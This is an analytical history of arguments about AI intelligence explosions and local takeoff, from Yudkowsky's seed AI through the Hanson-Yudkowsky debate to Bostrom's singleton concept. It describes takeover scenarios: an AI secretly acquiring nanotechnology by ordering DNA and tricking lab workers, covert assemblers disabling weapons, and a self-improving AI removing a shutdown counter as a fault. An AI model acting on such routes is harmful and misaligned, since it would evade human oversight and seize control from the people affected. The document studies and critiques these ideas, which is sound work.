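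The Soviet Union, the rival Drexler had in mind, dissolved within six years, and nobody has built the assembler Drexler described. Many products are now called nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, distinguishes them from atomically precise manufacturing because they can't be programmed to build large objects.

As with Good's dates, a missed forecast alone is no evidence about what would happen once someone built the technology. But some of these misses also count against the mechanism. Computers reached the speed Moravec said was required, but not the intelligence he expected, so the country with the most hardware wouldn't automatically have had the most capable AI.

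The lack of assemblers is a bigger problem for applying Drexler's argument to AI. Drexler could explain how the leader would turn its lead into an army within days only because the leader in his scenario had assemblers, machines that could copy themselves and build weapons. If very capable AI comes first, its owner starts with ordinary factories, mines and supply chains, and has to stay ahead until the AI invents a faster way to manufacture or finds a way to win without one.

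## Seed AI in early Singularity Institute writing, 1996 to 2008

Between 1996 and 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's intelligence explosion as something one small project could set off on purpose. At first he wanted to do this as soon as possible, but he later warned that a careless project would kill everyone. In both versions, the first machine to improve itself gains control of the physical world, and its makers influence what happens only through the goals they gave it.

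### Infinite speed in four years

Yudkowsky was 17 when he put the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in 1996. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), a blog post, quotes its opening question: if computing speed doubles every two years, what happens when computer-based AIs do the research? His answer was the series that he later brought to the 1998 debate on Vinge. The researchers run on the hardware they improve, so each doubling halves the calendar time that the next one needs:

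2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which point computing speed is infinite.

The result depends on every doubling taking the same two years of the researchers' own time. If each doubling instead needs *r* times as much thinking as the last, each interval is *r*/2 times the one before, and the series adds up to 4/(2 − *r*) years as long as *r* is less than 2. If *r* is 1.5, speed becomes infinite after eight years instead of four. If *r* is 2, every doubling takes two years forever, which is just the ordinary trend. The value of *r* can't be determined from the trend alone, because the number of people working on chips also grew while the trend held. Any step that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, such as building and testing new chips, would also keep speed from becoming infinite.

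Readers of the Extropians' mailing list raised other objections within a day or so. Hanson (1996) wrote that computer power isn't the same as smartness. Another subscriber replied that it didn't need to be, since the series starts from human-level machines and extra speed alone would be enough to continue it. Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that hardware was doubling steadily, arguing that memory bandwidth was hardly rising.

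The essay's series describes a whole industry, with no project in the lead. But this kind of growth would make a lead far more valuable than steady doubling does. If two isolated projects followed the series six months apart, the first would be only 1.14 times as fast as the second when the second started. It would be 7 times as fast a month before reaching its limit, and more than 180 times as fast a day before. Two isolated chip industries are hard to imagine, though, since chipmakers sell to everyone. Yudkowsky next moved the feedback from hardware to software, where one project could keep the gains to itself.

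### A program that rewrites itself

LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, an announcement on the Foresight Institute's site, he described a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. It can start out much less intelligent than a person. It improves its own design, uses the improved design to find further improvements, and continues until it is far above human level.

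In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how to build a seed AI. He didn't expect a program to get far by tuning code it didn't understand. The programmers would have to explain everything to it, from the low-level code up to the reasons behind the architecture, in a form it could use and change. "General Intelligence and Seed AI", a short book that the Singularity Institute released in May 2001, developed the same idea of a system designed to understand itself. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided a mind into five layers: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

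He soon changed his mind about how many people this would take. In the original plan he argued that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted to create an entire industry first. Volunteers would write a new programming language called Flare and an open-source AI architecture called Aicore. Companies would adopt them because they made software cheaper, and a final project would turn the result into a seed AI. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to get started, and that $100 million to $1 billion should definitely be enough to succeed.

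The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000. Soon afterwards Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. A private team would now build the seed AI in three stages, without an industry and probably without open source. He gave a better understanding of seed AI as the main reason for the change. Nobody had built even a partial working version, so the case for a small team rested on a theory of how minds work.

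That theory's reason was that if most of the difficulty lay in getting the system to the point where it could improve itself, the programmers would have to write only the beginning, and the system would write the rest. Hardware would not be an obstacle either, because the team might rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars.

Yudkowsky's plan was to build a seed AI before nanotechnology arrived. He thought a war fought with nanotechnology could wipe out the human race, and he put even odds on the technology arriving by 2010. At the rate of progress at the time, he didn't expect AI until about 2020, so he set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, and preferred 2005. He hardly discussed rival AI projects, because at that stage he thought it would be good if any of them succeeded.

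### The laboratory in the basement

In Yudkowsky's account, a superintelligent program would use Drexler's assemblers to turn its intelligence into power. He wrote that the Institute should keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement if it could afford one. The laboratory would have a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that the program would need a couple of days, or at most a couple of weeks, to develop full molecular nanotechnology with that equipment, but added that he was no expert and could be "totally off base". The assemblers would then spread and copy themselves in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

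This scenario amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, though it doesn't use the term, and its author was looking forward to it. No government would have agreed to it or known about it beforehand, and people would no longer have working weapons by the time they knew there was something to resist.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology as fast as physics allows. It would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought this was unavoidable, given how fast self-improvement could go, but that the designers could influence how the AI would use the power.

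One possible use was the *Sysop Scenario*, named after the system operators who run computer networks. The AI would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. People could do as they liked with themselves and their own surroundings, but killing or harming someone without their consent would be impossible, much like breaking a law of physics. A Sysop would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Yudkowsky distinguished its physical power from a dictator's social power. He argued that people have an evolved tendency to abuse power, which is why human ethics warns against collecting too much of it, and that a well-designed AI needn't have that tendency.

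Even if he was right about that, people could not correct a Sysop whose designers had made a mistake. Courts, elections and rival states give people ways to stop a bad ruler whose intentions they misjudged, but none of these could overrule the Sysop, so its design would have to be right before the takeoff started.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for assuming such an extreme takeoff. The first was engineering caution. Someone who builds a toll bridge should assume low traffic when forecasting revenue and very heavy traffic when deciding how strong to make it. Likewise, a safety method should work even if the AI goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours and has its own nanotechnology. This is a sensible design rule, but it isn't evidence that the takeoff will be that fast. The second reason was that he considered an ultra-rapid takeoff the most likely outcome, a belief that needs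 separate evidence.

### From hastening to fear

In 1999 Yudkowsky was mostly afraid of delay. He planned for the AI to improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He wanted it to have a goal system with precautions, but his "nightmare scenario" was that the Institute's board would lose its nerve at the last minute, or insist on adding unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He wanted the engineers to make the final decisions, and thought that even a worldwide vote probably wouldn't help. He was ready to move the project to Australia or China if American law got in the way.

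By June 2001, Yudkowsky was treating the AI itself as a danger. He wrote that an unfriendly superhuman AI loose on the Internet would be a total loss for humanity, and that one locked in a basement with only a text terminal probably would be too. He also noted that the point at which takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting itself, not on how much work anyone has done on its goals. A project might therefore reach that point before it was ready.

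His makeshift safeguard was a counter of the system's improvements to itself. If a system normally made 1,000 a day, it should stop improving itself after 50,000 that no programmer had approved, and shut down at 51,000. The program would have to check the count after every improvement, since the system could change a lot in an hour. He admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff made up of a few very good improvements, and that a more mature AI might treat the safeguard as a fault and remove it.

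He still wanted to build a superintelligence, however, and he still opposed regulation and relinquishment. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), he proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agreed. This was partly to keep the programmers from imposing their own values on everyone, and partly to give people less reason to fight over who wrote the AI's goals. The plan still called for a single AI that nobody could resist. He went from trying to hasten superintelligence to fearing it between roughly 2000 and 2004, and in autobiographical posts from 2008 he treated his earlier confidence as a serious error.

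### The pile under the stands

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the fullest statement of the warning for a book that Bostrom co-edited. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), compares a self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain of fissions dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. As the team added layers one at a time, *k* rose smoothly, but the reactor's behaviour changed suddenly once *k* passed 1. At 1.0006, its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asked readers to think of *k* as the number of further improvements that each self-improvement makes possible. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in total before the process stops, while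 at 1.0006 the process never stops. On this analogy, steady progress in AI research could produce a sudden jump, and people who judged the coming speed of an AI by the speed of the research would be badly wrong.

The comparison shows well how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but it is a much weaker guide to speed. At a *k* of 1.0006, one doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Fermi's reactor went through that many in two minutes because a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If a round of self-improvement took a day, the same *k* would give a doubling time of more than three years, and a rival a few months behind would have little to fear. An explosion that takes hours needs *k* well above 1 or very short rounds, and the reactor is not evidence that self-improving AI would have either.

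Neutrons are also all alike, so the thousandth fission is as easy as the first. As with Good's successive machines, if each improvement to a program is harder to find than the last, *k* falls as the system improves and can drop below 1 again.

### A week by post

The chapter also revises the story of the basement laboratory. Yudkowsky expected a mind running a million times faster than a human brain to seek tools faster than human hands. It might work out how to design proteins with specific functions, e-mail the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and pay or trick someone into mixing the vials they sent back. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine, which would build better ones. He thought the whole process might take about a week. In the 1999 version, the Institute planned to give the AI the equipment. In the chapter, the AI obtains it without anyone knowingly helping,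 then uses it to turn the world's atoms to its own purposes.

One part of this has since become much easier. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and researchers have used similar methods to design new proteins. But nobody has made a protein machine that builds other machines to order. Such a machine would need many parts that work together in a real liquid, and researchers usually find out whether such a design works by testing it. A superintelligence might need fewer tests than people do, but a one-week timetable allows hardly any.

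### One actor, a majority or everyone

If an AI could gain that much power that quickly, what could anyone do beforehand? Yudkowsky sorted the possible strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

| Strategy | Who must act | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, since one defector can ruin it | Unworkable |
| Majoritarian | Most voters, legislators or countries | Sometimes workable, given decades of effort |
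| Local | One group with enough talent, will and money for a specific task | Possible if one group's success is enough |

Yudkowsky thought that a general promise never to build dangerous AI would fail, because everyone would have to keep it and somebody would always break it. A friendly AI, however, could protect the world even if only one small team built it. If the takeoff were sharp enough, the first AI to cross the threshold would gain a sudden advantage, which would make a mistake in its design fatal but would also let a friendly AI stop any later one from doing harm.

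The local strategy implicitly requires unanimity, though, because it fails unless every careless project in the world is slower than the careful one. The careful project will usually be slower, since it has an additional problem to solve. Yudkowsky therefore had to argue either that a small group would understand intelligence much better than everyone else, or that understanding it well enough to build it would also make people careful. He had argued for something like the first since 2000. Neither was a safe assumption even then, and the strategy also gives everyone who believes in it a reason to hurry.

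### What the evidence amounted to

Yudkowsky's main example of a self-improving program was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to discover new ones, including rules for discovering other rules. It won a national spaceship wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, and Yudkowsky also cited its work on circuit design. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI. In 2001 he found it disturbing that nobody had treated switching Eurisko on as a risk, when Manhattan Project physicists had at least calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

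But Eurisko is stronger evidence against large returns than for them. Lenat guided it, threw out its bad ideas and claimed more than half of the credit for the tournament victory. One of its rules earned a high score by listing itself as a discoverer of other successful rules. The program eventually stopped finding much that was new, so in the chapter's reactor analogy, the only system anyone had tested had a *k* below 1. Lenat decided that it needed a huge store of ordinary knowledge and spent the following decades building one.

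Yudkowsky half expected simple self-improving systems to stop improving. His plan included a compiler that would optimise itself, but he thought it would end up superbly tuned without producing any new ideas. He also worried that a worldwide pool of AIs sharing improvements might make all the easy gains in two days and then produce nothing interesting. Real self-improvement, he thought, would start only when a system had a spark of creativity. He may have been right, but on this view no result from an existing program could count strongly for or against an intelligence explosion.

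His other evidence was human evolution. In 1999 he joked that it was a historical fact that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, and he expected a similarly sharp jump as an AI passed human level. The chapter argues that fairly modest changes to ape brains led to enormous differences in ability. This is some evidence that there are no steep diminishing returns just below human level. It isn't evidence about self-rewriting, since no ape redesigned its own brain, and much of human power comes from language and from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. In *New report*, a 2013 announcement of a longer paper on these questions, Yudkowsky cautioned that the growth of hominid brains doesn't directly show how intelligence scales with brain size.

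### Trained networks

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks. For this argument, their most important difference from a seed AI is that their abilities are not in their code, which is short, but in billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using enormous amounts of data. Nobody wrote these weights or can read most of them. A network that tried to rewrite itself as a seed AI does would have no commented source code explaining what each part is for.

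In a 2001 table of assumptions, Yudkowsky listed two features that today's neural networks have. He thought an AI would be easier to keep friendly if it were made of neural nets that can't see into themselves, because it couldn't fully rewrite its own goals. He thought it would be harder to keep friendly if humans couldn't inspect its thinking, because it could hide bad intentions.

The cost of the largest networks also weakens the case for a small team. Their developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on chips and electricity, and a good theory of how the mind works hasn't turned out to be a substitute. Large companies and the states where they operate could now plausibly get the lead, rather than a few programmers with an insight.

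None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, since a network that is good at AI research can help design and train its successor, which can then do the same. But so far each major round of improvement has included a long training run on a lot of hardware. If a round takes months, rivals have far more time to notice the work and copy or steal it than if it takes hours on a rented computer.

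## The debate on local takeoff, 2008 to 2014

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether one small AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected their long series of posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

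By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

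### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself and use them to make still better ones, until its costs are low enough that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this, and why the story should be more believable with an AI in place of the tools.

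The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals their first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never said that his team would take over the world, but it was skilled, early and working on the kind of loop that UberTool needs. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

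Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart couldn't have succeeded, but he thought the tools had failed to improve the part of the work that mattered. Word processing makes it easier to cut and paste, but it doesn't produce good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that speeds up its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more improvements. Later passes bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never past 25%. In his reactor analogy, *k* is only 0.2.

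A small company also gets most of its technology from other people. Yudkowsky calculated that if a company creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% rise in its productivity speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

On this explanation, Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed more than they seemed to realise. Both implied that a project can't outgrow the world while it relies on the world for most of its progress. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this limit because, unlike Engelbart's mouse, it could take over more and more of the work that outside engineers had been doing. Hanson saw no reason to expect an AI project to be so much more self-sufficient than Engelbart's.

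### What the first farmers and factories kept

Hanson relied on economic history. He divided it into *growth modes*, long periods of fairly steady growth, each much faster than the one before. The doubling times below are rough figures from his work.

| Growth mode | Began about | World economy doubled about every |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years |
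| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |
| Hanson's forecast for the next mode | perhaps already due | week to month |

As the last row shows, Hanson denied that one project would keep the gains, but he wasn't predicting slow progress. Early humans shared almost none of their advantage with other apes, while the first farmers and industrialists kept much less of theirs. Britain dominated much of the world for a time, but other countries copied its factories. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to how easily innovations leak to others, since people can imitate a farm or a factory but a chimpanzee can't imitate a human brain.

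He also listed conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. Leads tend to be smaller if competitors can learn about each other's work, follow the same standards or need inputs from one another. They tend to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this was one of the main reasons human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't.

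Yudkowsky objected that the growth modes extend a trend past a change in its cause. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the steady improvement in computer chips. If minds a million times faster replaced them, he said, progress should speed up regardless of the past trend.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's own theory should then fit the past. If the largest jumps come from changes to whatever does the designing, human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps looked similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farming much. Yudkowsky answered that his theory supported only loose, qualitative conclusions and that he hadn't meant to derive growth rates from it. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that such a change would cause a future speedup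 if such changes hadn't caused the past ones.

Yudkowsky's best answer was that changes of this kind had been rare, so most of history concerns other kinds of change. That is reasonable, but it means history offers little support for his theory. Hanson's evidence was thin too. His series has only a few entries, and he put the chance that it wouldn't continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

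Hanson's forecast of speed is also in some tension with his confidence that leads would stay small. He thought the leading project to make computer copies of human brains could hardly be much more than a year ahead. At one doubling a month, a year's lead is 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,100. A project that started with a ten-thousandth of world output and grew at that rate by itself would reach about 40% of the original world output before anyone else began. Hanson must therefore assume that no project can grow that fast by itself, because such growth depends on many firms trading with each other.

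### Why chimpanzees didn't keep up

Yudkowsky's main argument was about *recursion*, meaning a process of improvement that improves itself. Natural selection produced better and better animals, but the animals very rarely changed how natural selection worked. People then developed science and technology with brains that stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would have no such fixed part, so he expected its growth to be unlike any earlier growth.

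He also expected sudden jumps from *cascades*, in which one improvement makes several more possible. Farming, for instance, led to surpluses, cities, specialists and writing. An *insight* such as calculus makes many problems easier to solve, and Yudkowsky thought that programmers with an insight into intelligence might leap ahead of those without it.

His favourite example was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their genetic material, yet chimpanzees have far less than 95% of human technology. In a dialogue he wrote, a sceptic predicts that chimpanzees will be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas, and that humans will trade with chimpanzees even if chimpanzees are worse at everything. The other speaker replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than the chimpanzee's help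 is worth.

Hanson accepted the example but thought it showed how much depends on barriers to the spread of innovations. Useful genes can hardly cross from one species to another, so the improvements in human brains could spread only as humans did. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation. He asked Yudkowsky what would prevent one AI's discoveries from reaching the others, and said he was still waiting for a clear argument on this key point.

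Yudkowsky replied that the most important discoveries would be changes to the design of minds, which people couldn't install in their own brains. He also thought that AI projects had too little in common to use each other's improvements easily, and noted that even ordinary AI programs shared very little knowledge. Hanson expected builders to converge on common standards, as they had with other technologies, because an AI that could use content from many sources would beat one that had to produce everything itself.

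Yudkowsky was probably right about human brains, but that doesn't show that one project would win. He acknowledged that many unfriendly AIs might trade improvements, take off together and destroy humanity. Humans would then be in the position of the chimpanzees, but no AI would have a decisive advantage over the rest. His case for a single winner also required AI designs to stay too different for projects to share improvements, and so far they haven't. Most leading developers now build versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and many training methods have spread quickly between companies.

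### Leads of a week, a day and an hour

Yudkowsky gave more attention to rival projects in a post on nanotechnology. He imagined a hundred groups trying to build machines that copy themselves, with one succeeding a week early. The nanotechnology researcher Rob Freitas had calculated that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but the leader would still need to design weapons or some other means of governing, which might take much longer. Self-copying also comes in degrees. A factory might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 90%, with other countries close behind at each stage and still holding their nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nobody would get a sudden military advantage this way, a more cautious view than Drexler's claim that a lag of one day could be fatal.

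Yudkowsky thought the race would become much less stable if the researchers were software. If copies of human brains ran at 10,000 times human speed, they would do more than a year's work in an hour, and a one-day lead would amount to about 27 years of work. They could use the first hour to make themselves ten times faster, and do more than ten years' work in the next. If nanotechnology let them build their designs immediately, they wouldn't have to wait for factories either. His general point was that small leads become more dangerous as a project handles more of its own research and supply chain.

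This scenario depends on very fast computers being available when the software first works. Yudkowsky said that if the first copies ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give no special advantage. He didn't expect the scenario to happen, because he thought someone would use such powerful computers to build an unfriendly AI first.

### Shulman's guest posts

Hanson thought that copies of human brains, called *emulations*, would probably come before hand-coded AI. He expected dozens of groups to try to build them once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leading group would start selling emulations when they became cheaper than skilled workers, and its rivals would soon catch up. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about the risks of AI, argued in guest posts that this scenario could also produce a local takeoff.

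Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing equipment the project has, and the efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

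If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes the intervals ten times shorter. A doubling time of a year would become about five weeks. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, growth is slower than exponential, and if it rises faster, growth is faster than exponential. Shulman expected the workforce to grow greatly at the start. A few thousand human researchers would have worked on the project until an emulation was cheaper than a person, and the project could then run millions of copies on existing server farms. A government could take over the computers it needed. A company could sell music, games and books made by its emulations, without disclosing their origin, and use the money to rent more hardware.

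Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that the leader would give up rent on every emulation it used for its own research, and that profits from emulations would give a company no special advantage in improving them, because anyone with money can pay for research. The economist James Miller, who also contributed a guest post, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that only the leader would know how to make a cheap emulation, so it would get far more research for its money than anyone else.

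Hanson's argument works only once emulations are for sale, because rivals can't hire them while the leader keeps them all. Hanson thought the leader would probably find the revenue from selling irresistible, which is plausible for a company with investors to pay. A government that feared its rivals might wait much longer to sell.

Shulman expected governments to take over. He described a state that copies a few carefully chosen, loyal experts, tests the copies exhaustively, and regularly restores them from old versions so that their values don't drift. The copies control the state's robots, watch its population and do its research until the state can dominate the planet. Hanson answered that emulations weren't especially suited to war and were like other technologies that lower costs. He warned that people who assume everyone else is preparing for total war will start preparing for it themselves.

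Shulman then pointed out that Hanson's own scenario requires a lot of control. In Hanson's economy, employers make millions of copies of a trained emulation and evict them from their hardware when their skills become obsolete. If owners can get whole groups of copies to accept eviction, Shulman argued, a government could use similar methods to keep its copies loyal while it took over the world. If they can't, the emulations will probably seize the owners' wealth. Hanson suggested milder ways to prevent revolts, such as devices for disabling hardware, staggered replacement and retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. These might well be enough to collect debts but not to run a conquest, so Shulman's dilemma isn't conclusive. Shulman also asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to succeed. Hanson gave no number, saying that Shulman first had to provide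 a convincing model of how a totalitarian world government would arise.

### Few insights or a great deal of knowledge

Several of these disputes rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, had stalled because it lacked the kind of insight that lets people skip most of a search. If so, one team might find the missing idea and pull ahead. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation, a shortage of ordinary knowledge, plausible. In that case, progress would require a huge stock of knowledge that no small team could gather, and much of it would be useful to everyone.

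Yudkowsky and Hanson each said a little about what would change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to discard his theory if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the historical data. After Hanson and a reader directed him to research on the sources of innovation, he retracted a remark that economists leave them unexplained. Hanson wanted a specific reason to think that an AI's improvements wouldn't spread, and expected most "fooms" to be slow unless someone gave a positive argument for an exception.

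Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong's page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky relied again on the comparison with chimpanzees. Hanson argued that being "better" at thinking mostly means having many separate abilities, each of which somebody has to develop.

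Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the question more precise. He asked about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much better an AI gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He described three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more work. If the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work, a million units of work yield a gain of 6. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises the gain to only about 6.000003.
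- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short delays).** An AI rewrites its software or buys or steals more hardware, and uses each gain to get the next.

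Fermi's reactor shows how much the delays matter. About 0.6% of its neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement is more like the reactor Fermi built, even if every improvement is large.

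Yudkowsky again used human evolution as evidence for large returns. He argued that if each step were exponentially harder, going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it had not. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that one AI would keep its improvements to itself. A worldwide population of AIs could also have a *k* above 1, and if they traded their discoveries, they might all speed up together. Yudkowsky therefore discussed local and distributed explosions in a separate section. He wanted each side to state its assumed returns as a curve that historical evidence could contradict, but left this as an open problem.

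Hanson was still unconvinced in July 2014, when he responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". He thought that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task. But he couldn't accept a local takeoff within weeks, because one machine would have to become better at software innovation than everyone else put together, who would also be trying to innovate. He wrote that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

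In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and within days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could quickly overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task and that general intelligence would need a great many such tools.

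## How Bostrom named and formalized the idea, 1998 to 2014

While others argued about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, Nick Bostrom asked what sort of world order would follow if someone prevailed. He first gave that outcome a loose label and, over sixteen years, developed an argument about how an AI project could bring it about.

### A word without a definition

On 22 November 1998, Bostrom (1998), then at the London School of Economics, told the Extropians' mailing list that he was "still looking for a really good definition" of a *singleton*. He hoped to finish a paper on it over Christmas. He already knew that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with having a single mind, since a singleton could contain many independent minds. Robin Hanson had modelled a race to colonise space in which competing settlers burn up resources that everyone would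 do better to conserve. Bostrom thought that a world with such a race couldn't be a singleton, because it would be wasteful as a whole. He left the singleton's goals open, and one possible goal was to let humans and their successors do as they liked without coercion.

The paper came much later. Bostrom wrote *What is a Singleton?* in 2005, working from informal remarks he had published in 2002, and a journal printed it in 2006. Efficiency had dropped out of the definition. What mattered now was a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could:

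1. prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and
2. control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A wasteful dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would fit this definition, though it is hard to reconcile with the 1998 one. A government of the whole Earth would not fit if independent space colonies were within reach.

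Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic republic or an invincible machine, but also a world dictatorship or a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced. Advanced cultures would together count as one agency if they all came to hold the same basic values, and so would a world that followed a single moral code. If followers of the code had to treat each other better than outsiders, it would spread to everyone once enough people followed it and could check on each other, because outsiders would then gain by joining. Bostrom also imagined a machine that enforced a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

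All of these can solve global coordination problems. Because the concept is so broad, evidence that the world will unite in some way is not evidence that anyone will conquer it.

### The case for and against a single power

Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races, wasteful competition to colonize space, and evolutionary pressures that might have terrible results. It could also stop a state, a small group or one person from using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He recognized that whoever had such an advantage might form their own singleton, but answered that people could create a fairer one first.

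The main argument against a singleton was that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. When one country adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these remedies. Trying to create a singleton by force while others still had significant power would also be dangerous.

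The *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence for a final step to one power, because political units have also been getting smaller. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom expected better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder. He thought a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might last forever.

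He also described a more direct route, in which an agency might get a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and then use its superiority to stop others from catching up. He cited Drexler, who had described how assemblers could give one state such a lead. By 2005 Bostrom had described both the lead and its result, but had not yet explained how an AI project would get so far ahead.

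### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom gave that account in chapters 4 to 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 4 deals with speed, and rests on one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. *Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past a *crossover* point, the system supplies most of it, and since a better system supplies more, *O* then rises with *I*.

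One can conclude little from the equation without specifying *R*. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that *O* equals *I*. It starts with an intelligence of 1 and at first improves by 10% a year.

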